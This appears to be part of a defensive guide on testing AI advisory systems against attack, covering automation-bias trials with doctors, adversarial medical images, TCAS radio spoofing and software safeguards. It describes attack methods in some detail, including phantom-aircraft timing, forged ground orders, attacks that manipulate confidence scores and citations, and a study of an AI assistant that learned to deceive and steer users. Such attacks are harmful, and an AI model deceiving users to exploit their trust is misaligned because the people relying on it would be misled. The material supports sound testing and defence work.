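In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 physicians in dermatology responded to an AI system's advice. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In the 171 cases where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64.3 percent of the time. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong,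 the physician gave up the right answer 35.4 percent of the time.

An attacker would care most about the 35.4 percent figure. It is only a starting point for estimating what an attacker could achieve, because CORA made its errors without being attacked.

### Designing the trial

A trial needs at least three conditions: no advice, sound advice and manipulated advice. For the hospital's scan tool, it makes sense to split the manipulated-advice condition and to add a condition for the tool's ordinary mistakes.

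| Condition | Image | Advice | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Original | None | How well radiologists read alone |
| Sound advice | Original | Right | Reliance on right advice |
| Ordinary error | Original | A mistake the tool really makes | Reliance on accidental errors |
| Hidden attack | Changed too slightly to notice | Wrong | Reliance on manipulated advice when the radiologist can still see the truth |
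| Visible attack | Tumour convincingly removed or added | Wrong | Whether the radiologist can still judge independently |

Different radiologists should read the same scan under different conditions, so that the hardest scans don't all end up in one group. A radiologist who reads a scan twice needs time between readings to forget it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) left six weeks between readings without AI and readings with it.

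Testers should also decide beforehand what counts as following wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors, counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. In an attack test, the same rule would exclude wrong answers that the attacker didn't choose.

#### Time pressure and rare attacks

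Participants should work at their normal pace and with normal distractions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. The review explained over-reliance on automation by how people divide their attention. A radiologist with a quiet afternoon to read ten scans has more attention to spare than one with a full list. Likewise, an operator in a trial should have other alarms to deal with.

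Attacks in a trial should also be rare, because people who see bad advice every few minutes learn to distrust the advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, notes that a highly accurate model can make people more likely to accept its errors. A trial with frequent errors may therefore make users look more careful than they would be at work.

But rare attacks make a trial expensive. To estimate $w$ to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, when it is somewhere near one half, testers need about

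$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 384$$

attacked readings. If each radiologist reads 100 scans and 30 of them are attacked, 13 radiologists are enough. If only one scan in 100 is attacked, the trial needs 384 radiologists. The true numbers are higher, because several readings by the same person tell testers less than readings by different people.

One compromise is to give each radiologist several sessions of ordinary advice and then insert one or two attacks near the end. Testers should report results from the first attack separately, since a radiologist who notices it will be on the lookout for the next. They can warn participants in the consent form that the tool may be wrong without revealing when.

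### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

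| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely than the very experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would matter to an attacker who wants to cause false alarms.

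These percentages are not reliance rates. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so the study can't rule out that the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder, and some wrong answers may not have matched the suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Still, the choice of mammograms is very unlikely to explain a fall of 37 to 60 points.

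A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3 percent of readings without the AI and 23.3 percent with it. The share fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 percent for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experience protects readers fully, particularly since Dratsch and colleagues found that it protected them only partly.

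#### A trial with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wanted. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

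Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9 percent with unmodified recommendations and 73.3 percent with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unmodified recommendations and 76.1 percent with flawed ones.

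The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than this, because only half of the cases contained an error and, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports, about 70 percent of the participants consulted the model. GPT-4o's age hardly affects the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were measuring the physicians.

The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient. That is a reasonable model for a clinic, but not for a cockpit.

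#### Pilots and plant operators

The closest aviation evidence on attacks is the simulator study by Smith and colleagues, in which nearly all the pilots obeyed false collision advisories until they turned the advisories off. The study is more realistic than the medical trials in one respect, because the pilots had to act in real time. But pilots are supposed to obey these advisories, so following a false one isn't a lapse of judgement. The researchers also didn't mix in genuine advisories to measure $r$, and their false alerts were common.

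The results for doctors are a poor guide to how operators would respond to a control-room language model. The best way for a chemical plant to estimate how often its own operators would follow manipulated advice is to run a trial in its training simulator.

### Accidental and chosen errors

In the medical studies, the wrong advice came from the system's ordinary mistakes or from errors researchers added for testing. An attacker can choose which case to alter, when to alter it and how to word the advice. The same person may therefore have a higher $w$ for errors an attacker chooses than for accidental ones.

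The best case to attack depends on the attacker's goal. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Lu et al. (2023) found that the timing of attacks affects how much trust people lose, and that they lose the most when the model errs on a task they feel highly confident about. They then built a method that estimates a person's trust in the model and uses it to decide when to attack, which outperformed simpler strategies in their evaluation.

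An attacker is more likely to get bad advice accepted in cases where people are unsure. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. People's trust in the wrong answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.73 for difficult questions and about a point less for easy ones. The participants were university recruits and online workers who rated their trust but didn't have to act on it, so the study shows which cases are vulnerable but doesn't give a value for $w$.

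Later work has combined the two goals. *Learning to Lie*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a quiz in which three people worked with an AI assistant without knowing it was hostile. The assistant learned to predict how their trust would change and used these predictions to steer the group towards worse decisions. Such an assistant could give good advice for a while so that people believe its bad advice when it matters. A trial that only inserts errors at random would not test for this strategy.

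Errors chosen by an attacker aren't always more dangerous than accidental ones. A series of phantom aircraft broadcasts, or an absurd instruction planted in a maintenance note, may be easier to spot than an honest mistake. The trial should therefore use advice that the model produced under successful attacks, presented as the user would see it.

If one of the attacker's goals is to damage trust, the trial also has to continue after the attack. Testers can measure $r$ before and after it, using genuine warnings both times. If $r$ falls, the attack has succeeded even if nobody acted on a false alarm.

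### When the person sees the same altered image

A radiologist can look at the scan as well as the tool's advice. How much this helps depends on what the attacker changed.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained neural networks to remove cancerous tissue from mammograms or insert it into healthy ones. They then tested an image model on altered versions of mammograms it had originally classified correctly. The alterations caused it to misclassify 251 of 363 cases (69.1 percent). It classified 42 of 44 cancer cases as healthy after the cancerous tissue was removed, and reported cancer in 209 of 319 healthy cases after such tissue was inserted.

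Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They studied 100 examples, each showing the original, the altered version and the difference between them, before judging another 440 mammograms.

| Experience | Altered images spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised as real, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
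| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

On average, the five radiologists spotted 46 percent of the altered images before the training and 49 percent after it. Radiologists at work would probably spot fewer, because these five knew that some images might be fake and were looking for them, though radiologists at work can also compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask for a diagnosis, so their study doesn't provide a reliance rate.

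The image model is now outdated. Even without an attack it recognised only 59.5 percent of the cancers in the test, and newer attacks, such as the false text messages that Zhang and colleagues put into surgical videos, don't need to alter any anatomy. The result for the radiologists will stay relevant longer, because an attacker who changes what the scan shows can lead the tool and the radiologist to make the same mistake for the same reason, so the second opinion isn't independent.

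#### Changes too small to notice

Zhou and colleagues thought that an expert may easily catch an attack that changes a scan's pixels imperceptibly, because the expert can still see the correct finding in the scan and notice that the tool's output is different. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues could also check the advice against the image, since their mammograms were unaltered, but most of their answers were incorrect when the suggestion was incorrect.

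An almost invisible change to an image might also bias what the radiologist sees. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this with ordinary photographs in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture. The researchers designed one to make neural networks lean towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like version, with no time limit.

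With the smallest change, 2 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, people picked the version the researchers predicted 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A neural network that hadn't been used to design the changes picked it 85.3 percent of the time. Larger changes had a larger effect on people, but they made few errors even at 16 levels when they only had to name what was in a single picture.

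The earlier *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed with neural networks on adversarial images at close to chance levels once the researchers controlled for details of the experiment. The two studies' results conflict on whether there is an effect, but any effect is small. Neither study tested radiologists on scans, but an attacker who makes tiny changes to a scan probably has to rely on the radiologist trusting the tool, since the changes would hardly affect the radiologist's own reading.

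### Is human review a safeguard?

A maker may argue that bad advice does no harm because a competent person reviews it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is a well-known criticism of this argument. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so oversight gives a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. He proposed that an agency be required to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

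Green wrote about government decisions, but safety bodies have similar doubts. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that human oversight can add risk. EASA wrote in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether radiologists and AI catch each other's errors.

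Human review also stops some bad advice. The physicians who used CORA kept their own right answers against wrong advice nearly two thirds of the time. In the aneurysm study, false marks didn't change how often the most experienced readers called a scan unremarkable. Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers much less than right ones, with averages of 4.47 and 5.76. A maker who wants credit for human review should measure how much bad advice it stops, using the users and attacks the maker expects.

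#### Training

The 44 physicians in Pakistan had trained for 20 hours and still did worse with flawed recommendations. Because all of them were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, training helped two of the five radiologists spot altered images and made the least experienced one worse at it. One of the two who improved also rejected many more real images. These radiologists trained alone, without explanations, so better teaching might have worked. Until someone shows that it does, a training certificate is weak evidence that a user will resist an attack.

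#### Judging the case first

The physicians who used CORA committed to an answer to every question before they saw its advice, so they had something to compare the advice with. They still gave up a right answer about one time in three when CORA gave a wrong one.

The order in which people see the advice may matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026), a medical benchmark, summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. But this result is about overall performance, which can improve even if people follow more of the wrong advice.

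Slowing people down may help too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a forced pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. It also tested giving participants arguments against the AI's answer when their trust was high, and adjusting explanations to trust in this way cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent. A forced pause is practical for a radiologist but not for a pilot who has to climb immediately.

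A first judgement also leaves a record. If a hospital notices that its radiologists have begun to drop their own findings whenever the tool disagrees, it can investigate before anyone knows whether an attack occurred.

#### Showing the reasons

US device law gives weight to whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, but showing people the reasons doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

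In the CORA study, physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched in 76.9 percent of cases with a supporting citation and 34.0 percent without one. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without a supporting citation but only 8 of 23 with one. These numbers are small, and the cause is uncertain because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its citations more favorably. But the pattern suggests that people do check the reasons for advice, and that they are misled when a wrong answer cites a source that appears to support it.

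The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

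### How an attack can defeat a careful reviewer

An attacker who can change the advice can often change the information that people use to check it.

One possible safeguard against automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release on the mammography study, is to show how confident the system is. This could help with ordinary mistakes if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. But the pixel attack PGD increases the model's loss, which for a typical image model is

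$$L=-\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the scan shows a tumour and $p$ is 0.60, the loss is 0.51. When the attack has pushed $p$ down to 0.01, the loss is 4.61, and the screen says "99 percent healthy". The attack that changes the answer also produces the false confidence, without any extra effort by the attacker.

A traffic light based on other models is harder to fool unless all the models receive the same manipulated data. In their trial, Qazi and colleagues put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and the three rating models presumably received an unaltered case. If an attacker had put a false test result in the patient's record, all three might have rated the wrong recommendation highly and turned the light green.

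Explanations have a similar weakness. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 points out that a system may explain its decisions clearly and coherently but inaccurately. Fan and colleagues studied attackers who can shape the explanation of an answer but can't change the answer itself. People said they relied on the explanation about 65 percent of the time, and in those cases their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. The most persuasive explanations read like expert writing, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone.

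Bayes' rule shows what a reviewer loses. When the reviewer sees a supporting citation, the odds that the advice is right change as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{supporting citation}\mid\text{advice right})}{P(\text{supporting citation}\mid\text{advice wrong})}$$

For the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the percentages reported by Chanda and colleagues imply that 143 of CORA's 168 right answers had a supporting citation, as did 11 of its 24 wrong ones. Supporting citations were therefore about 1.9 times as common with right answers as with wrong ones (0.85 divided by 0.46), which makes them a modest reason to believe CORA. If an attacker planted a convincing document for every wrong answer, all the wrong answers would have a supporting citation, and the ratio would fall to 0.85. Supporting citations would then be slightly more common with wrong advice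 than with right advice, so finding one would give a reviewer who checks every citation no reason to believe the answer.

If an operator in the control room asks the language model for its reasons, the model will correctly summarize the planted note, and opening the note will only confirm the summary. The operator can discover that the note is false only by checking evidence the attacker can't tamper with, such as a second gauge on a separate circuit.

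A trial can test this. The attack team should control everything on the screen that it could control in a real attack, including confidence scores, explanations and cited documents. Only half the operators should have the second gauge. If $w$ is low only for operators with the gauge, the plant should treat it as part of the safeguard and give operators time to check it.

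## The software between the adviser and the action

An operator can check an adviser's claim against a second gauge, but ordinary software can make the same comparison before the data reaches the model. It can also limit the effects of the advice afterwards. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 lists such measures, including a mechanism that detects problems and switches to an alternative, and a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits.

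The checks matter even when the adviser has no fault, as with the collision-avoidance system TCAS II. In the spoofing experiments, its rules worked as written, but it gave bad advice because the radio replies described an aircraft that wasn't there. Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks don't address this problem.

### Two radio attacks on TCAS

To create a false aircraft in their 2024 tests, Longo and colleagues first broadcast an invented identity. The TCAS unit then began to query it, and they answered with a false altitude and a carefully timed reply. Modern transponders wait 128 microseconds before they reply, compared with 3 for the older type, which leaves an attacker more room to answer early. The researchers' equipment could reply reliably after about 100 microseconds. That is 28 microseconds early, so the aircraft seems nearer by

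$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\times 28\ \mu s\approx 4.2\ \text{km}$$

An attacker within 4.2 kilometres of an airliner could therefore make a phantom appear right beside it. In 200 trials with a phantom just close enough to count as a threat, the resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear. An airliner at cruising speed covers 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds, for which Longo and colleagues estimate a success rate of around 80 percent. But airliners cruise at an altitude of about 10 kilometres, out of reach of an attacker on the ground. An aircraft near an airport is a more realistic target because it is lower and slower, so it stays in range for longer.

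The attacker can often choose the advice. A phantom above an aircraft in level flight triggers a "descend" advisory, and one below it triggers "climb". The phantom can also pose as an aircraft with its own TCAS. Two real units coordinate so that they don't both climb, and if their choices conflict, the unit with the lower identification number has priority, so the attacker only has to give the phantom a lower number than the target's.

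The second attack suppresses warnings. To reduce needless alarms where aircraft fly close together, such as on parallel approaches, ground stations can order a TCAS unit to become less sensitive. The order includes no proof of who sent it. In the tests, a forged order immediately switched the unit to a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. The unit returns to normal after 240 seconds unless it receives another order, so an attacker could keep many aircraft in this mode by sending each a few messages.

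Longo and colleagues did all this inside a shielded enclosure with no other traffic on the frequency. Outside the enclosure, an attacker would need a powerful transmitter and a way to filter out other aircraft's signals. An attacker who wanted to cause a false resolution advisory would also need to know the target's precise position.

### The CISA advisory of January 2025

The researchers reported both flaws to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025. The advisory covers version 7.1, the current standard, and all earlier versions.

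| | False aircraft (CVE-2024-9310) | False ground order (CVE-2024-11166) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Raise a false warning or change a recommendation | Suppress a warning |
| Attack complexity in CISA's scoring | High | Low |
| Severity score out of 10 (CVSS version 4) | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Fix | None available | Upgrade to ACAS X, or to a transponder that meets the standard DO-181F |

CISA judged that both flaws require very specific conditions and are unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory. That was a reasonable view of the false aircraft at the time, but it fits the false ground order less well. The advisory's closing text describes both attacks as highly complex, but CISA scored the false ground order as low in complexity, and Longo and colleagues thought someone with limited expertise could carry it out.

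Moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, would not eliminate the problem of false aircraft either. In a simulation separate from their cockpit study, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) attacked ACAS X and triggered alerts in 44 percent of runs, rising to 79 percent at lower altitudes. The aircraft deviated from their paths by an average of 590 feet.

In their 2026 paper, Longo and colleagues disputed both of CISA's main conclusions. They offered the false alerts near Washington in March 2025 as evidence of an attack outside the laboratory, although interference explains those alerts at least as well. They also demonstrated a version of the attack that imitates the older type of transponder. TCAS spreads the radio pulses of an altitude query over 21 microseconds, while an identity query takes only 8. If no final pulse has arrived after 8 microseconds, the attacker knows it is an altitude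 query and can answer before it ends. The older protocol is simpler to imitate, but the attacker can't single out one aircraft. The test hardware also cost more, about $25,000 compared with $10,000 for the 2024 attack.

They respond to "no mitigation" with a method for locating the transmitter. During a resolution advisory, an aircraft broadcasts the direction and distance of the supposed intruder. The method starts with a thousand guesses at the transmitter's location and gives more weight to those that fit each new broadcast. In simulations of the most likely attack, the median error was 855 metres. With the Washington data, two aircraft were enough to narrow the search to about 4.3 square kilometres. This could have happened within an hour of the first alert, and the alerts lasted for three hours.

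This would help the police, but the first crews would still get the false advice, so CISA's statement holds for anyone hoping to prevent an attack. The method fails if the phantom imitates a modern transponder, because the broadcast then leaves out direction and distance. It also requires someone to watch for attacks, and GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had no defined way to monitor and detect all such radio threats in real time.

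### Checking the inputs

#### Authentication

If every reply carried a cryptographic signature, a TCAS unit could reject replies from unknown senders. The current specification doesn't allow this, because a unit has to accept any correctly addressed message. Adding signatures would also take many years, and until every aircraft used them, an attacker could imitate one that didn't. The unit would have to treat the phantom aircraft as real, because ignoring a real aircraft is worse than raising a false alarm.

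A tester would send unsigned messages, messages with forged signatures and replayed recordings of genuine messages, and check that the system rejects them all. The tester also needs to check that the system still accepts every message it should. Even perfect authentication doesn't prevent suppression, because an attacker can drown out the genuine signals. Authentication also proves only who sent a message. In the chemical plant, the contractor who planted a false calibration record had a valid login, so a signature on the record would have been genuine.

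#### Plausibility

A plausibility check compares an input with something the attacker would find hard to fake as well. For TCAS, Longo and colleagues favour two such checks, partly because airlines could add them to one aircraft at a time. The first measures the closing speed from the shift in the signal's frequency and compares it with the speed at which the reported distance is shrinking. The second measures the vertical angle from which the signal arrives. If the other aircraft is $\Delta h$ higher and at distance $R$, the angle above the horizontal should be

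$$\theta=\arcsin\frac{\Delta h}{R}$$

In the Washington incident, the aircraft were at about 1,200 feet, one pilot put the phantom 600 feet higher, and the median distance was 370 metres. A signal from a real aircraft at that position would arrive from 30 degrees above the horizontal, while one from a transmitter on the ground 2 kilometres away would arrive from about 10 degrees below it, a difference of 40 degrees.

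But if the attacker puts the phantom 600 feet lower to force a climb, the signal should come from 30 degrees below, and the discrepancy is only about 20 degrees. TCAS units may be wrong by up to 27 degrees when they measure horizontal direction. If their vertical measurements were as poor, a check that allowed for that error would stop the false "descend" but not the false "climb".

Testers should run a check like this on genuine encounters as well as false ones, because it can hide real aircraft. Suppose it rejects 95 percent of phantoms and 1 percent of real aircraft, and one threat in 1,000 is a phantom. It would then reject about ten real aircraft for every phantom it caught. An attacker might also try to make a real aircraft look implausible so that the check suppresses the alert. Keeping the alert and marking it as doubtful would be safer, although a pilot has only seconds to use that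 information.

Some designers use machine learning in the check itself, for example to detect unusual inputs. The National Academies committee warned in 2025 that such detectors also make errors and that nobody can fully verify them before the system is in use.

### Limiting the advice

Fixed limits restrict the output to advice that engineers have approved in advance. TCAS, for example, advises only vertical manoeuvres and gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. Software around the control-room language model could similarly discard any suggested feed rate outside an approved range, or any suggestion to ignore an alarm.

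Limits are easy to test because the tester doesn't need the model. A simple program can send values just inside and just outside each limit, along with garbled text and empty messages. But limits can't supply a warning the model failed to give, and they don't stop wrong advice that falls within them. For example, "climb" is within the limits at 5,000 feet even when the right advice is "descend".

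Anyone who can change a limit also gains power over the adviser. The forged ground order worked because engineers had built in a legitimate way to restrict TCAS's advice. Testers should treat every such limit as an input and try to change it without permission.

#### Run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269, sets out a more general version of this idea, called run-time assurance. It covers functions that are too complex to approve by the usual means or that weren't developed to aerospace standards. A monitor watches the function while it runs and switches to a simpler alternative that engineers trust if the behaviour becomes unsafe. ASTM offers this as an alternative to assuring the function at the design stage, but the run-time assurance components must themselves meet design assurance requirements.

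Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides about an earlier edition, applies the approach to machine learning. The learned component may behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding architecture should keep this from affecting safety. For instance, a neural network could choose the escape manoeuvre, and the aircraft could fall back on the rules of TCAS II if that manoeuvre would take it too close to the ground.

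The approach works well against a network that gives wrong advice on true inputs, including one with a planted backdoor, but it protects much less against false inputs. If the monitor learns about other aircraft from the same radio replies as the network, it will approve a "descend" that avoids an aircraft that doesn't exist, and the fallback rules would probably recommend the same thing. So the test has to include false inputs that reach the network, the monitor and the fallback at once, and at least one of the three needs a separate source of information.

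An attacker may also want the monitor to step in. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) describes "model bypassing", in which the attacker creates conditions that keep the system from using the model. The association complained that groups writing aviation standards for machine learning were at that time considering unintentional errors but not attacks.

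#### When the advice stops

After a monitor withdraws advice, the user has to manage without it. The National Academies committee recommended that when a system's reading of its surroundings is uncertain, it should gather more information and act more cautiously. An advisory component could display a clear message that no advice is available, along with the raw readings. In the test of the forged ground order, the cockpit display showed that TCAS had changed mode. A crew who noticed would still have traffic advisories, air traffic control and what they could see from the cockpit.

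To test the fallback, the tester withdraws the advice at the worst moment and measures how long people take to notice and whether they can finish the task. A design should fail if withdrawing the advice leaves a blank screen that looks the same as "no danger". Even a good fallback only partly protects against suppression, since the attacker can still take the advice away. Repeated withdrawals could also damage trust.

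### How an adviser becomes an actor

TCAS II uses the same collision logic on airliners whose autopilot can fly a resolution advisory as it does on other aircraft, but on those airliners it is part of a fully autonomous system. Longo and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter the flight path of such an airliner directly.

The difference may be small for the first false alert, because nearly all the pilots in the cockpit study obeyed the early alerts anyway. It grows once the crew suspect that the traffic isn't real, because a pilot flying by hand can decline the next advisory by doing nothing, while a pilot with this autopilot has to intervene in time or have already turned the advisories off. There is still a good case for the feature, since an autopilot doesn't hesitate or fly the wrong way, as a crew did before the collision over Überlingen. Whether it makes flying safer overall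 depends on how common false alerts are compared with human mistakes, and attacks could make false alerts more common.

Other connections between advice and action are harder to see. Suppose the plant's control software applies the language model's suggested feed rate after 60 seconds unless the operator declines it. The operator formally has the last word, but silence now counts as consent. If $u$ is the share of wrong suggestions that nobody answers in time, and $w$ the reliance rate for the wrong suggestions that someone does answer, the share that takes effect is

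$$w'=u+(1-u)\,w$$

With $w=0.35$ and $u=0.40$, that is 61 percent. An attacker would choose a moment when the operator is busy and $u$ is high.

Pre-filled orders influence the action less directly. A hospital's software might copy a recommended drug and dose into the prescription form, so that the doctor needs one click to accept the recommendation and a dozen to change it. The doctor still signs every order. Testers can measure the effect of pre-filling by giving doctors the same wrong advice with a blank form and with a completed one, then comparing the reliance rates.

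In other cases, the advice can take effect without anyone reading it. If scheduling software uses the scan tool's ratings to sort the radiologists' queue, an attacker who changes "urgent" to "routine" delays a patient's diagnosis before any radiologist has seen the scan. TCAS has a similar connection, because each unit takes the other aircraft's chosen manoeuvre into account when the two units negotiate.

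Makers can't find all these connections, since customers often add them later. A hospital or plant can look for them by having the adviser issue harmless but distinctive advice, then checking every connected system for changes.

### Separation from safety functions

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is also for owners and operators. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. CISA and Australia's cyber security centre wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and published it on 3 December 2025. According to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), the first of the guidance's four principles is to understand the particular risks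 that AI brings to operational technology.

The risks CISA names include models that drift over time and ways around a plant's safety processes, and the second is more relevant to an advisory component. Suppose a language model suggests that a pressure sensor is faulty, and maintenance software automatically takes that sensor out of service. If the emergency shutdown system depends on the same sensor, the model's advice has disabled part of that system, even though the model never sent it a command.

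A plant that wants to claim usage level C or D for its adviser needs evidence that this can't happen. A segregation test provides some. It assumes that the attacker has already won and controls every word of the advice, so its result doesn't depend on how robust the model is. For the chemical plant it could go as follows:

1. Engineers list the functions to protect, such as the emergency shutdown, the pressure alarm and the display of raw readings.
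2. They replace the model, in the training simulator or on a copy of the control system, with a small program that outputs whatever the tester chooses.
3. For each protected function, the tester sends the worst advice anyone can think of. This includes plausible lies, such as "the sensor is faulty", and extreme settings. It also includes text that other software might mistake for a command, thousands of messages a second, and silence.
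4. While this goes on, the tester simulates a real emergency, for example by raising the pressure past the shutdown limit.
5. The function passes if it works as fast and as reliably as it does with the adviser unplugged.
6. If the function depends on an operator, real operators take part, and the tester measures whether they still respond to the alarm.

For TCAS, the tester could send "descend" to the display and the autopilot when the aircraft is close to high ground, and check that the terrain warning still sounds and takes priority. TCAS can't be separated from the flight path, because its purpose is to change it, but the terrain warning should work whatever TCAS advises.

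A few successful runs are weak evidence that a function is very reliable. If the function fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 such runs. Automation makes this feasible for the shutdown system, but not for the step with operators. Engineers should also inspect the wiring and the software, since confirming that a connection does not exist is better evidence than any number of runs.

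Passing doesn't rule out harm, since bad advice within the approved limits can still make the plant need its shutdown system more often.

Separation can also depend on people keeping to an agreement. In the letter about the Washington alerts, members of the U.S. House of Representatives reported that the FAA had approved the Secret Service's counter-drone equipment only for a particular frequency range and with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies. The FAA concluded that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside those terms and had switched it on without announcing it. A segregation test of the approved configuration might well have found no problem, so the tester should also try settings that people could use by mistake.

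## Acceptance criteria for advisory and for fully autonomous systems

The tests on the model, its users and the surrounding software produce separate figures, such as an attack success rate or a reliance rate, which an approver has to combine into a decision. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test, which produces observations, from an audit, which determines whether the evidence is good enough to support a stated claim.

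It makes sense for the approver to decide first how much harm is tolerable when someone attacks the component, then set limits for the model, the people and the software that together keep harm below that level. Starting from a model score is less reliable, because the same error can be serious in one situation and minor in another. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of a missed speed-limit sign, which is more dangerous on a busy highway than on an empty one.

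### From a successful attack to harm

An attack that changes an adviser's recommendation causes harm only if the model gives wrong advice ($S$), the person follows it ($F$) and nothing corrects the mistake in time ($N$). For an attacked case, the probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(S)\times P(F\mid S)\times P(N\mid S,F)$$

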